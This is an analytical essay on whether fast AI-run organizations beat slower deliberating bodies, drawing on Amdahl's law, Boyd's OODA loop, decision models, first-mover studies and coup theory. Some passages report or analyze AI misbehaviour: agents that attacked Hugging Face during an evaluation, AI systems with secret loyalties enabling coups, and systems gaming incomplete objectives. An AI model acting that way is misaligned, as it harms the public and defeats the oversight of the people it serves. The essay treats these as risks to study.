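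These results fit the idea of a critical path, since the teams did well where the work could overlap and badly where it couldn't. The study also gives some support to central direction, because agents working independently amplified errors about 17 times, compared with about 4 times under a central coordinator. But Kim and colleagues measured how well the agents did, not how long they took, and they used models from 2025. Newer models may coordinate better, or may need less coordination because one agent can do more alone. In the study, adding agents helped little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks.

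Patel expects almost all miscommunication to disappear when identical copies can exchange their internal representations instead of text. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) are less confident about agents that hand work to one another. A small misunderstanding can spread quickly down a chain of such agents, because each tends to carry out any request that doesn't break a rule. The paper calls for agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them. This would catch some errors but bring back some of the waiting that Patel's firm is supposed to avoid.

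Tomašev and colleagues also disagree with Patel's claim that copies would have no reason to pursue anything except the company's profits. A developer can give an AI system an incomplete objective, and the system may then score well without doing what the developer wanted. Tomašev and colleagues think the cost of checking for this in high-stakes tasks may sometimes make a human worker cheaper.

Better communication would not remove every delay either. Sumner's agents sometimes stopped for minutes because one slow search had frozen the computer's disk.

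### The speed-up formula

A simple formula shows how much faster a whole cycle becomes when AI accelerates only part of it. Let s be the share of the cycle that stays at human or physical speed, and let k be how many times faster the rest becomes. If the original cycle takes one unit of time, the slow part still takes s and the rest now takes (1 − s)/k. The speed-up is therefore

1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

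Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fifth of a cycle stays slow (s = 0.2) and the rest becomes 100 times faster (k = 100), the whole cycle becomes only 4.8 times faster. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s, which here is 5.

| Share that stays slow | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
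|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The sale of the wells originally took 30 days to become final. Suppose 6 of those days go to steps that AI can't speed up, and agents do the other 24 days' work 100 times faster, in just under 6 hours. The sale then becomes final after 6 days and nearly 6 hours, so the town, which needs 6 days, can still stop it. If the agents were 1,000 times faster, the town would still have about half an hour to spare.

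The firm would gain much more by cutting slow steps. If it cut 3 of the 6 slow days, the sale would become final after about 3 days and 6 hours, and the town would be almost 3 days late. A firm that already has fast agents therefore has more reason to avoid inspections, approvals and slow partners than to buy faster agents.

Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's account of the company's *When AI builds itself*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is named for the same problem.

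Researchers disagree about how much of AI research stays slow. The post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that making researchers' labor 5 times faster would double overall progress. Anthropic's own estimate, as the post interprets it, is that doubling progress would require making labor about 40 times faster. By the formula, about 38 percent of the process stays slow on the first estimate and about 49 percent on the second. Progress could then become at most 2.7 times faster on the first estimate and 2.1 times faster on the second.

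METR later estimated that progress was running at about twice the earlier rate and saw nothing to stop it from accelerating further, which is hard to reconcile with either limit. One explanation is that s is not fixed. Agents may first take over coding, then the analysis of results, and later some of the planning, so work counted as slow one year becomes fast the next.

### Which steps stay slow?

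Some steps depend on physical processes. A pumping test, which measures how much water a well can supply, may have to run for a day or more, and the concrete in new treatment works needs time to harden. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says that even an AI system that could improve itself would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. AI research has physical limits too, because experiments need computing power, and OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

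Other delays come from people outside the organization. Courts set their own hearing dates, and a regulator may have to leave time for public comments. The buyer's agents can have the contract for the wells ready in an hour, but the company selling them may need approval from its board, which doesn't meet until next month.

The buyer's owner may also be slow if she insists on approving every contract. She could save time by approving in advance all purchases below a certain price, but she would then discover a bad purchase only after it was made.

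Laws that require a human to approve decisions may not keep a firm slow. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, imagines that almost every country still requires company directors to be human. In the story, many of these directors let AI systems do much or all of their work, so the legal step remains but takes hardly any time. Its author says it is not a prediction, but the example shows why s depends on how people handle approvals as well as on whether the law requires them.

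The formula also describes only one cycle at a time. An organization can work on a hundred other purchases while it waits for a court. Each purchase may take as long as before, but it completes many more in a year, which could overwhelm a council that considers one matter at a time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR found in its own investigation, also published in August, that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

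Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. That day, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and it later paused some training.

Tracing the source took nine days from the start of the attack. OpenAI then took less than a day to decide to shut down the service and do so. By then the attack had been over for a week. Better monitoring might have let OpenAI stop it, but faster decisions would have saved a few hours at most.

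The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of how fast a large group of agents can act together, but nobody directed it, so it doesn't show what one person or controlling system could achieve with them. It also involved few of the steps that slow down an ordinary business. The agents didn't wait for anyone to agree, whereas the investment firm needs an inspection, a willing seller and its owner's approval to buy the wells.

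## Does the OODA loop show that the faster side wins?

People who expect fast AI organizations to beat slower rivals often rely on John Boyd, as *The Consensus Bottleneck* does. Boyd was an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and then spent years studying why some armies beat others. He published almost nothing and presented his ideas as slide briefings, which he kept revising. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) is a posthumous edition of the briefings.

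Boyd started from air combat. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, so that its pilot could switch maneuvers while a pursuer was still reacting to the previous one. In his briefing "Patterns of Conflict", he argued more generally that to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better still, get inside the opponent's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

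In the water example, the town observes when its water manager reads the notice that the wells are for sale. He orients when he works out what the notice means. If he remembers a private buyer doubling the charges in a neighboring town, he will see it as a threat, while a manager without that memory might file it away. The council then decides to bid and acts by submitting an offer. The seller's reply gives the town something new to observe.

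Boyd thought orientation was the most important step. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a briefing from the 1980s, he explains that it shapes how people observe, decide and act. In his final sketch of the loop, from 1995, arrows run from orientation straight to observation and to action, because people with well-trained habits can act without making an explicit decision. Grant Hammond, who edited the 2018 collection, points out that Boyd never drew the popular diagram of four arrows in a circle.

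Suppose the investment firm changes its offer for the wells every 4 days, and the town needs 6 days to respond. The council answers the first offer on day 6, two days after the firm replaced it. It starts on the second offer right away but falls further behind, answering on day 12, just as the firm makes its fourth.

Boyd expected repeated mismatches like this to destroy the opponent's ability to act together. People who keep finding that events don't fit their picture of the situation stop trusting the picture, and then stop trusting one another. His list of the effects runs from uncertainty and doubt through mistrust and confusion to panic and chaos, and *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* treats them as degrees of collapse.

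If the firm changed its offer only every 10 days, the council could answer each one in time and would avoid this trouble. The council could also keep up with hourly changes if it voted once to beat any offer below $5 million.

### Boyd's case against tight central control

Boyd did not expect a centrally run organization to be faster. In his account, every level of an army has its own loop, and a loop takes longer as commanders try to control more levels and details. He blamed senior officers' "obsession for control" for stifling new tactics in the First World War. He also criticized the American military for responding to failed operations by adding sensors, computers and communications to one giant command system.

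Boyd preferred the German army's approach, in which a superior told a subordinate what to accomplish and the subordinate chose how to do it. Boyd compared this to a contract, because the subordinate could object that the task was infeasible or that he lacked the resources for it. Commanders also named a *Schwerpunkt*, the main effort that every other unit had to support. Small units could then act quickly without waiting for headquarters, which worked more slowly. Boyd advised decentralizing tactics but centralizing strategy, so senior commanders still decided aims and resources.

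An owner follows this advice when she tells her agents what the wells are worth to her and lets them negotiate. The town can do the same by voting on a price limit and letting the water manager bargain below it. After the vote, he can bargain as fast as he could if one person had set the limit.

For this to work, the people at the bottom must understand a situation in much the same way as those at the top. Boyd thought they would learn to do so by going through many varied experiences together, which would also build trust. Commanders would still need to check for misunderstandings. Boyd quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the 1967 war, who visited his units and listened to their radio networks. Gavish once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters.

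### Copies that start with the same training

Boyd quotes the German general Günther Blumentritt, who said the system depended on officers who had received "exactly the same training during the long years of peace". Copies of one AI model have the same training from the start, so an AI organization might combine central aims with local initiative without waiting years for its staff to develop a common outlook. This is the best reason to think that Boyd's theory favors centrally directed AI organizations after all.

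There is little evidence that copies of a model coordinate well. The agents that translated Bun's code shared a model and still disrupted one another's work. Copies may also be less likely than Boyd's German officers to object to a bad order, if Tomašev and colleagues are right that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a rule.

Uniformity can also be a weakness. Boyd warned that a force with harmony but no variety becomes rigid and predictable, and he wanted people with different skills to share experiences. If the firm's agents run on a model that anyone can rent, the town could run the same model to guess the firm's next offer. A forged survey that fools one copy of the model will probably fool the others.

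### What would count against the theory?

Boyd gave three examples when he introduced the idea of a faster tempo: Germany's defeat of France in 1940, American F-86 fighters against Soviet-built MiG-15s in Korea, and the 1976 Israeli raid that freed hostages at Entebbe. The winners were quicker in some respect, but they also had other advantages. Many American pilots in Korea, for example, had more training and experience than their opponents. The examples illustrate Boyd's theory, but he chose only cases in which the faster side won, so they can't show how often it loses.

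Boyd's own list of blitzkrieg campaigns is more informative. It contains 12 successes and 5 failures, and the German army appears among both, sometimes in the same country and the same year. Boyd explained that attackers find it hard to keep up a fast tempo and stay coordinated when they must repeatedly shift their strength. He described a similar problem from 1918, when new German assault tactics succeeded for platoons and battalions but failed for whole armies because the assault troops were exhausted and supplies and communications couldn't keep up. Germany lost both world wars even though it was often the quicker side in battle.

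The theory's defenders can make it very hard to refute. *Speed versus Quickness*, a post on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, describes a contest in which side B has the faster loops but side A understands B's orientation better. It argues that Boyd would say A had the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of the action. This is a fair reading of Boyd, who put orientation first. But if "quicker" means having the initiative, then saying that the quicker side wins is close to saying that the side in control wins. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure each side's cycle time before they knew who won.

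An article from INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification of Boyd's work. In *Flying Camelot* (2021), the aviation historian Michael Hankins goes further and argues that the loop is so vague that admirers and critics can interpret it as they like. He thinks it describes ordinary learning and decision-making without adding much, though he does not think it is wrong.

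The theory also comes from contests between two opponents, such as dogfights, which may end within minutes. The sale of the wells involves a seller, and perhaps a court and a regulator, and the firm can't get what it wants by confusing them. A seller who receives a new offer every four days may even decide that the town is the more reliable buyer. Boyd found something similar in guerrilla wars. Guerrillas raid quickly, but they win by gaining the support of the population, which can take decades. His list of successes includes China's campaign from 1927 to 1949.

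### The cost of deciding too soon

A fast side can also defeat itself by acting before it knows enough. Psychologists study this risk with the *drift-diffusion model*, which describes a choice between two answers, one right and one wrong. The decision maker keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at zero. The score drifts toward the right answer at an average rate of v, while random noise of size σ pushes it up and down. The decision maker chooses the right answer if the score reaches a, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. A larger v means better evidence, and a larger a means more caution. The results are

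error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2av/σ²))

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²).

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and tanh(x) rises from 0 toward 1 as x grows from 0.

When v and σ are both 1, a decision maker with a threshold of 1 is wrong 12 percent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts the error rate to 1.8 percent, but decisions take 2.5 times as long. Doubling v while keeping the threshold at 1 also cuts the error rate to 1.8 percent, and decisions take only 0.48 units. More time therefore improves accuracy only if the decision maker uses it to collect evidence, and better evidence can make a decision both faster and more accurate.

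The model assumes that the right answer stays the same during the decision, which is exactly what Boyd's fast opponent tries to prevent. We can add his point by letting the situation change at random, at an average rate of λ. The chance that it has not changed by the time of the decision is

cosh(av/σ²) / cosh(a√(v² + 2λσ²)/σ²),

where cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). Multiplying this by the chance of being right gives the share of decisions that are both correct and still relevant.

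| Decision maker | Error rate | Mean time | Correct and still relevant if the situation changes every 2 units on average | If it changes every 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty (v = 1, a = 1) | 12% | 0.76 | 62% | 85% |
| Cautious (v = 1, a = 2) | 1.8% | 1.93 | 44% | 89% |
| Better informed (v = 2, a = 1) | 1.8% | 0.48 | 78% | 96% |

Deciding hastily works better than deciding cautiously when the situation changes quickly, but worse when it changes slowly. The better-informed decision maker does best in both cases, which supports Boyd's emphasis on orientation more than the popular emphasis on speed.

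Fast decision makers also get more chances to be wrong. In 100 units of time, the hasty one makes 131 decisions and gets about 16 of them wrong, while the cautious one makes 52 and gets about one wrong. If each correct decision earns $1 million, haste is still more profitable unless a mistake costs more than about $4.4 million. A firm that sets prices for thousands of small items can afford this many mistakes, but a firm buying waterworks probably can't.

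If the evidence is misleading, caution makes errors more likely. Suppose a forged pumping test sets v to −1, so that the score drifts toward the wrong answer. The hasty buyer is then wrong 88 percent of the time and the cautious one 98 percent, because studying the same false report for longer makes a buyer more confident in it.

A group can get better evidence by pooling what its members know. In this model, four people with independent evidence of equal quality can together match the better-informed decision maker in the table, if pooling takes no time. A council that hears from an engineer, an accountant, a farmer and a former waterworks employee may get some of this benefit, although the hearing takes time. Four copies of one AI model gain much less from reading the same report, but could gain more if each investigated something different.

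### Do faster firms do better?

For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt interviewed the top managers of eight microcomputer firms and reconstructed how each firm had made a major choice, such as whether to launch a product. The fast teams decided within about four months, while most of the slow ones took a year or more. The firms with fast teams performed better.

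The fast teams used more up-to-date information than the slow teams and considered more options at once, so their speed did not come from thinking less. They also had a way to end disagreements, which Eisenhardt called "consensus with qualification". Everyone discussed the question and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager most directly responsible made the choice, so one dissenter could not hold up the decision. Slow teams tended to keep looking for consensus until a deadline or an outside event forced a decision.

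The study covered only eight firms in one industry, so it can't rule out that success made decisions easier. For *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance* (2003), J. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster decisions predicted higher growth and profit in later years. Firms decided faster when senior managers controlled strategy but left daily operations to others, much as Boyd recommended. However, Baum and Wally measured speed from the chief executives' own answers, and some other quality, such as good management, could have produced both the speed and the profits.

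The benefit may also depend on the industry. In a 1991 study of 32 organizations, William Judge and Alex Miller found that faster decisions were associated with better performance in biotechnology but not in hospitals or textiles. This fits the model's result that haste helps when the situation changes quickly. But the fast teams in Eisenhardt's study took months to decide, so these studies don't show how a firm that decides in minutes would perform against one that takes a week.

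### Do democracies lose wars because they are slow?

Consultation does not seem to be a serious handicap in war, since democracies have won more often than dictatorships. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states since 1816 in *Democracies at War* (2002). They found that democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, while dictatorships won 60 percent. Among states that did not start the war, democracies won 63 percent of the time and dictatorships 34 percent.

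Reiter and Stam offered two main explanations. Elected leaders fear that voters will punish them for a defeat, so they start only wars they expect to win, and open debate helps them judge their chances. On this account, the time a democracy spends arguing about a war improves its orientation. Soldiers from democracies also fight with more initiative and better leadership, which is close to what Boyd wanted from subordinates.

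Critics dispute the result. Michael Desch argued in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that democracies often won because they were stronger or had powerful allies, and that their form of government hardly mattered. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes reanalyzed Reiter and Stam's data, which left out wars that ended in a draw and counted states that joined a war later as targets. When he included draws and put the late joiners in a separate category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam rejected his changes, and the dispute continues.

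The correction for late joiners matters because a state that joins a war later can choose when to enter, while a population facing a fast rival may have no choice. The 63 percent figure therefore overstates what we know about democracies under attack. None of these researchers measured how long each government took to decide. Their work is evidence against the idea that democracies are generally bad at war, but weak evidence about decision speed.

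The length of the war may matter too. D. Scott Bennett and Stam found in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (1998) that democracies are more likely to win early in a war, but become more willing than autocracies to accept a draw or defeat as the war goes on. This suggests that a patient opponent may be more dangerous to a democracy than a hasty one.

### Weapons that act on predictions

Military writers disagree about what happens to Boyd's loop when machines run most of it. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, argues for speed. It describes Ukrainian AI systems that search drone footage in seconds, a task that might take people hours. It predicts that within two decades AI systems will intercept hypersonic missiles under preset protocols, without waiting for a person. It also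 warns that an enemy could use decoys or false data to cause a misfire. The commentary presents no data on whether faster loops win battles.

White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks the loop is already changing in stages. In his account, systems such as the F-35 fighter's sensor display first merge observing and orienting into a single act of recognition. Other systems then anticipate what the enemy will do. In the last stage, which he calls "predict-act", a system acts automatically once its confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold. Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system, and the Phalanx gun on warships already work roughly like this. A commander decides beforehand when the machine may fire, instead of deciding whether to fire at each missile.

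This is a standing rule, and such rules suit missile defense well because a missile's path follows from physics, defenders have only seconds to respond, and failing to fire may be disastrous. A commander trying to work out why an enemy has moved troops toward a border has more time but can predict much less reliably.

White's worst case is a "flash war", which both sides could lose despite having extremely fast loops. A faulty sensor might lead one nuclear state's system to predict an attack and strike first, which would set off the other side's system before leaders on either side knew a crisis had begun. White compares this to 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and roughly a trillion dollars of value disappeared within minutes. He blames competing trading algorithms. American regulators later found that one large automated sell order had set off the fall, and prices recovered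 most of their losses that afternoon.

There is little direct evidence about these systems, partly because governments keep it secret. In *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) sorted 388 academic, military and institutional documents by theme. They concluded that AI shortens the loop and that people increasingly approve options generated by machines instead of working out their own. They also found that speed tends to take priority over precision. They studied what the documents discuss and did not compare the results of fast and slow forces.

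A reader replying to White argues that White misunderstands Boyd. The reader writes that a display combining sensor data gives a pilot better observations, but orientation also includes noticing what doesn't fit and being willing to drop a mistaken picture. A system's confidence score reflects its training data and the assumptions its developers made long before the battle. If the machine doesn't notice what doesn't fit and revise its picture, its loop is faster only in the popular sense of the term.

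White proposes that commanders demand near-certainty before a system acts in a murky crisis, and accept less in fast defensive fighting. In the drift-diffusion model, demanding more certainty means raising the threshold, a, which works well against random noise but not against deception. If an enemy's false signals reverse the drift from 1 to −1, a system with a threshold of 2 will report 98 percent confidence and be wrong 98 percent of the time. A second sensor that the enemy has not fooled would protect it better than a higher threshold.

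## When does moving first settle the outcome?

Boyd wrote about opponents who keep answering each other's moves, but the investment firm may need to move only once. If it finishes buying the wells before the town hears about the sale, it hardly matters how many decisions either side could make afterwards.

*Priority* means acting before others can, and it is different from tempo. Fast actors often get priority, but slow ones can too. A town that bought its wells in 1950 has priority over every firm that wants them today, however slowly its council votes. A shop that changes its prices every minute has a high tempo, but it gains no priority if its competitors can match each price.

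### Why would a first move last?

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the business research and identifies three main sources of lasting advantage. A first mover can take scarce assets, build up know-how or patents before its rivals, or win customers who would find it hard or expensive to switch.

The wells are a scarce asset. If the town had fifty equally good springs nearby, buying one early would gain the firm very little.

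Switching costs could protect the firm after the sale. Suppose it installs 8,000 water meters that work only with its billing system. If the town later builds a separate supply and has to replace the meters at $400 each, it must spend $3.2 million on them before it delivers any water.

Learning from production can also put a rival at a disadvantage. In some industries, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time a company doubles its total past output. If the fall is 20 percent, a company that has produced eight times as much as its rival has doubled its output three more times, so its cost per unit is about half the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). This advantage shrinks if the rival can hire the company's engineers or copy its methods.

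A first mover can also make a credible commitment. Suppose the firm builds a treatment plant large enough for the whole town. It can't recover the construction costs, so it would rather sell water cheaply than close the plant. The town might then decide against building a competing plant, which would probably lose money.

A first mover protects its lead most completely by controlling what others need to respond. Suppose the firm signs exclusive contracts with the only two companies able to build a rival supply. Even if the town notices on the first day and votes on the second, it will have nobody to do the work, so its action time in the response-time test is infinite.

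Going first also has disadvantages. Followers can copy a pioneer's work without paying for the research, wait to see what customers want, and use newer technology while the pioneer struggles to change its habits. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) adds that pioneers may acquire the wrong assets because they must choose while the market is still uncertain. It concludes from later studies that first-mover advantages fade over time, but are larger when rivals take longer to enter. Price and advertising usually have stronger effects than the order of entry.

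The finding about delay matters most for a deliberating population. A town that takes a year to respond instead of a week gives the firm more time to install meters, learn and sign exclusive contracts.

### Racing an equally fast rival

Economists use preemption games to study what happens when each side wants to move just before the other. Suppose two equally fast firms want the same wells, and the first to sign a contract gets them permanently. A firm that inspects the wells longer before signing pays for fewer hidden faults later, so the buyer expects to earn $1 million for every three days of inspection, up to $10 million on day 30. The loser invests its money elsewhere and earns $2 million. If both sign on the same day, the seller picks one at random.

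| | Firm B signs on day 21 | Firm B signs on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A signs on day 21 | $4.5 million each | A earns $7 million, B earns $2 million |
| Firm A signs on day 30 | A earns $2 million, B earns $7 million | $6 million each |

The firms would do better if both waited until day 30. But each earns more by signing on day 21, whatever the other does. If a firm expects the other to sign on day 21, it can raise its expected gain from $4.5 million to about $6.7 million by signing on day 20. The firms keep moving their dates earlier until about day 6, when winning earns $2 million, the same as losing.

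When two firms are choosing when to adopt a new technology, waiting makes the technology cheaper, but the first firm to adopt takes business from the other (Hoppe 2002, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*). Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that if each firm can see what its rival does and respond at once, the two race to adopt first until the leader and the follower earn the same. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, each firm had to commit to a date at the start and could not react to its rival, and the first adopter earned more.

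A slow opponent therefore makes moving first more valuable. Suppose one of the two firms drops out, so the other competes only with the town, which needs 22 days to respond. Because the remaining firm can act quickly, it can inspect the wells until day 21 and earn $7 million. If the town cuts its response time to 6 days, the firm has to sign by day 5, when the wells would earn it only about $1.7 million, so it would do better to invest elsewhere. The town would then get the wells despite still being slower than the firm, but it would have had little time to inspect them.

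Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the equal outcome does not generally extend to markets with more than two firms, and that both firms may wait and adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. In a patent race, however, a tiny head start can be enough to keep rivals out. According to Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, this depends on whether a firm that falls behind can leapfrog the leader.

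### What happened to the pioneers?

Firms that created new markets have often lost them. Earlier studies suggested the opposite, because they found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets on average. But most of these studies used databases that left out failed companies and relied on the survivors to say whether they were pioneers. In one database, 52 percent of firms said they were.

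Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead identified the first company to sell each product from articles and books, written where possible when the product was new. They traced pioneers in 36 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. One was Chux, which sold disposable diapers in 1950, eleven years before Pampers. Of the pioneers, 47 percent had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand. The average pioneer held 10 percent of the market, and only four of the 36 still led. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years.

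Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Only 8 percent of them had failed, and their average market share was 28 percent. They entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

These results depend on how broadly researchers define a product. Golder and Tellis name 3M's Thermofax as the first copier, but Lieberman and Montgomery point out that Xerox could count as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. If the categories are narrow enough, almost any successful company counts as a pioneer.

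Lieberman and Montgomery also describe a review by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon of 90 tests for first-mover advantage. VanderWerf and Mahon examined four questionable research practices, such as measuring only market share and ignoring differences in companies' abilities. They estimated that a study using all four had a 99 percent chance of finding an advantage, compared with 8 percent for a study using none. However, leaving out failed companies made no significant difference, which weakens one of Golder and Tellis's explanations for the earlier results. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman says that first movers on balance "don't do well", although going first is better in some circumstances.

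Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that much depends on how fast the technology and the market change. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005), an earlier version of the argument written for managers, gives examples:

- Hoover began selling upright vacuum cleaners in 1908. Technology and demand both changed slowly, so it had decades to build a dominant position.
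- Sony launched the Walkman in 1979. Demand grew quickly but the basic design hardly changed for ten years, and Sony still had about 48 percent of the market at the end of them. Its brand and marketing helped.
- Netscape was early in web browsers, where technology and demand both changed quickly, and Microsoft soon overtook it.

When technology changes quickly but customers are slow to buy, pioneers may lose money for years while rivals arrive with better products.

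So if AI speeds up technological change, it should shorten many product leads. That wouldn't help the town much, because faster invention wouldn't create a second aquifer. The successful followers in these studies also had years to enter, and they could make a similar product without the pioneer's permission. The studies are good evidence against a general rule that the first mover wins, but weak evidence about contests for a single asset.

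### Coups as contests over expectations

Seizing a government is the hardest first move to reverse because the winner may control the courts, elections and armed forces that others would use to reverse it. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of coups fail. The book's main example is Ghana, which had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981, according to Lawfare.

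Singh explains coups as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own army, and they especially don't want to be on the losing side, so their guess about who will win can matter more than which side they prefer.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer supports the government but has to choose a side. Ending up on the losing side would cost him 10 units, and joining plotters he dislikes would cost him another 2. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability p, his expected costs are

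joining the plotters: 2 + 10(1 − p)

staying loyal: 10p.

In this example, an officer who doesn't want a coup still expects to lose less by joining it if he thinks it is more than 60 percent likely to succeed. If every officer in an army were like him and thought this, they would all support a coup that none of them wanted.

Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains Singh's theory in an interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. The plotters may seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable. They may also call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers supported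 the government, as long as those soldiers didn't know how many others agreed with them.

Singh found that coup success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to project control. This fits his theory, though plotters who already have more support may also find it easier to capture a radio station.

Speed matters in a coup because the plotters have to persuade people that it will succeed, and they have to do so before loyal officers can confer. To stop them, the defenders need a public sign that others are resisting, not a long debate. The South Korean parliament gave such a sign in December 2024 when it voted against martial law within hours of its declaration.

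Even a successful coup may not last. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after widespread dissatisfaction. Its soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country could not function well without other people's cooperation.

### What would AI change about a coup?

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. A leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems and robots that obey only him. AI systems could also have secret loyalties and pass them on to later systems they help design. A small group could keep the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design to itself.

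The argument assumes AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote it, including robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. They don't expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, but they fear that leaders will push for such loyalty and get it.

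Much of the danger would remain even if AI were no faster than people. Robots that moved and thought at human speed could still carry out an order that human soldiers would refuse. They also wouldn't need to guess which side was going to win, so public resistance would not make them change sides. A population could call a general strike on the first morning and still lose if machines did the strikers' jobs.

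Without loyal machines, speed would help a leader less. A president with fast AI advisers could plan better and spread false claims of victory sooner, but human soldiers could still refuse to act. If only one group could break into the army's weapons, it might win even if its opponents noticed immediately. But speed may create that advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that if AI takes over AI research, the leading project will improve its systems much faster than its rivals.

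Secret loyalties in AI systems would make a population slower to notice a threat. Suppose a company sells the army AI systems that are secretly loyal to its chief executive, and he waits two years before using them. The public may have two years to respond, but it would not know it needed to. A good inspection of the systems might reveal the loyalty.

A leader can also take power slowly. In what Davidson calls an *executive coup*, an elected leader gradually fills the courts and legislature with supporters and removes the limits on his power. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader may move no faster than his opponents. He wins if each step is too small to unite them and he can keep his gains through the next election. AI officials who never resigned or leaked documents would make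 this easier, whether he moved quickly or slowly.

Making AI systems neutral might not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson gives the example of an automated army in which 10 percent of the systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The plotter would win because the neutral systems wouldn't resist. No such coup has happened, so these arguments show how one could work but not how likely it is.

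### Which moves lock in fastest?

Lock-in time depends on the kind of move. The times below are rough guesses for ordinary cases.

| Move | Time until others can't undo it at a bearable cost | What AI can shorten | What AI can't shorten by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price change | Usually never, because another price can replace it | The time needed to choose and post the price | Little else, because the move rarely locks in |
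| Public statement | Hours in a crisis, otherwise often never | Writing and spreading the claim before anyone denies it | The time people take to believe it |
| Contract to buy property | Days to months | Valuation, drafting and negotiation | Physical inspections, the seller's approval and legal waiting periods |
| New law | Months to years to pass, and longer for people to come to depend on it | Research and drafting | Votes, public notice and repeal by a later parliament |
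| Transfer of funds | Seconds to days | Choosing, preparing and sending the payment | Holding periods at a bank |
| Physical control of a site | Hours to seize, often years to make secure | Planning, and the search for loyal staff if machines can replace them | Travel, construction and resistance from people the new owner still needs |

AI most shortens the time it takes to lock in a decision when the remaining work is handling information and nobody outside the organization has to agree. Payments are the clearest example. Trading programs already compete over fractions of a second, and a vote on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, can release money without a bank's approval. Laws are at the other extreme, because a parliament still has to vote on them.

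One quick move can make a slower one harder to undo. Suppose the firm pays for the wells the day it signs the contract, and the seller uses the money that afternoon to repay its debts. A court could still cancel the sale a month later, but the seller could no longer refund the firm. The judge might have to either let the firm keep the wells or take them away without a refund.

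## How have self-governing societies answered fast threats?

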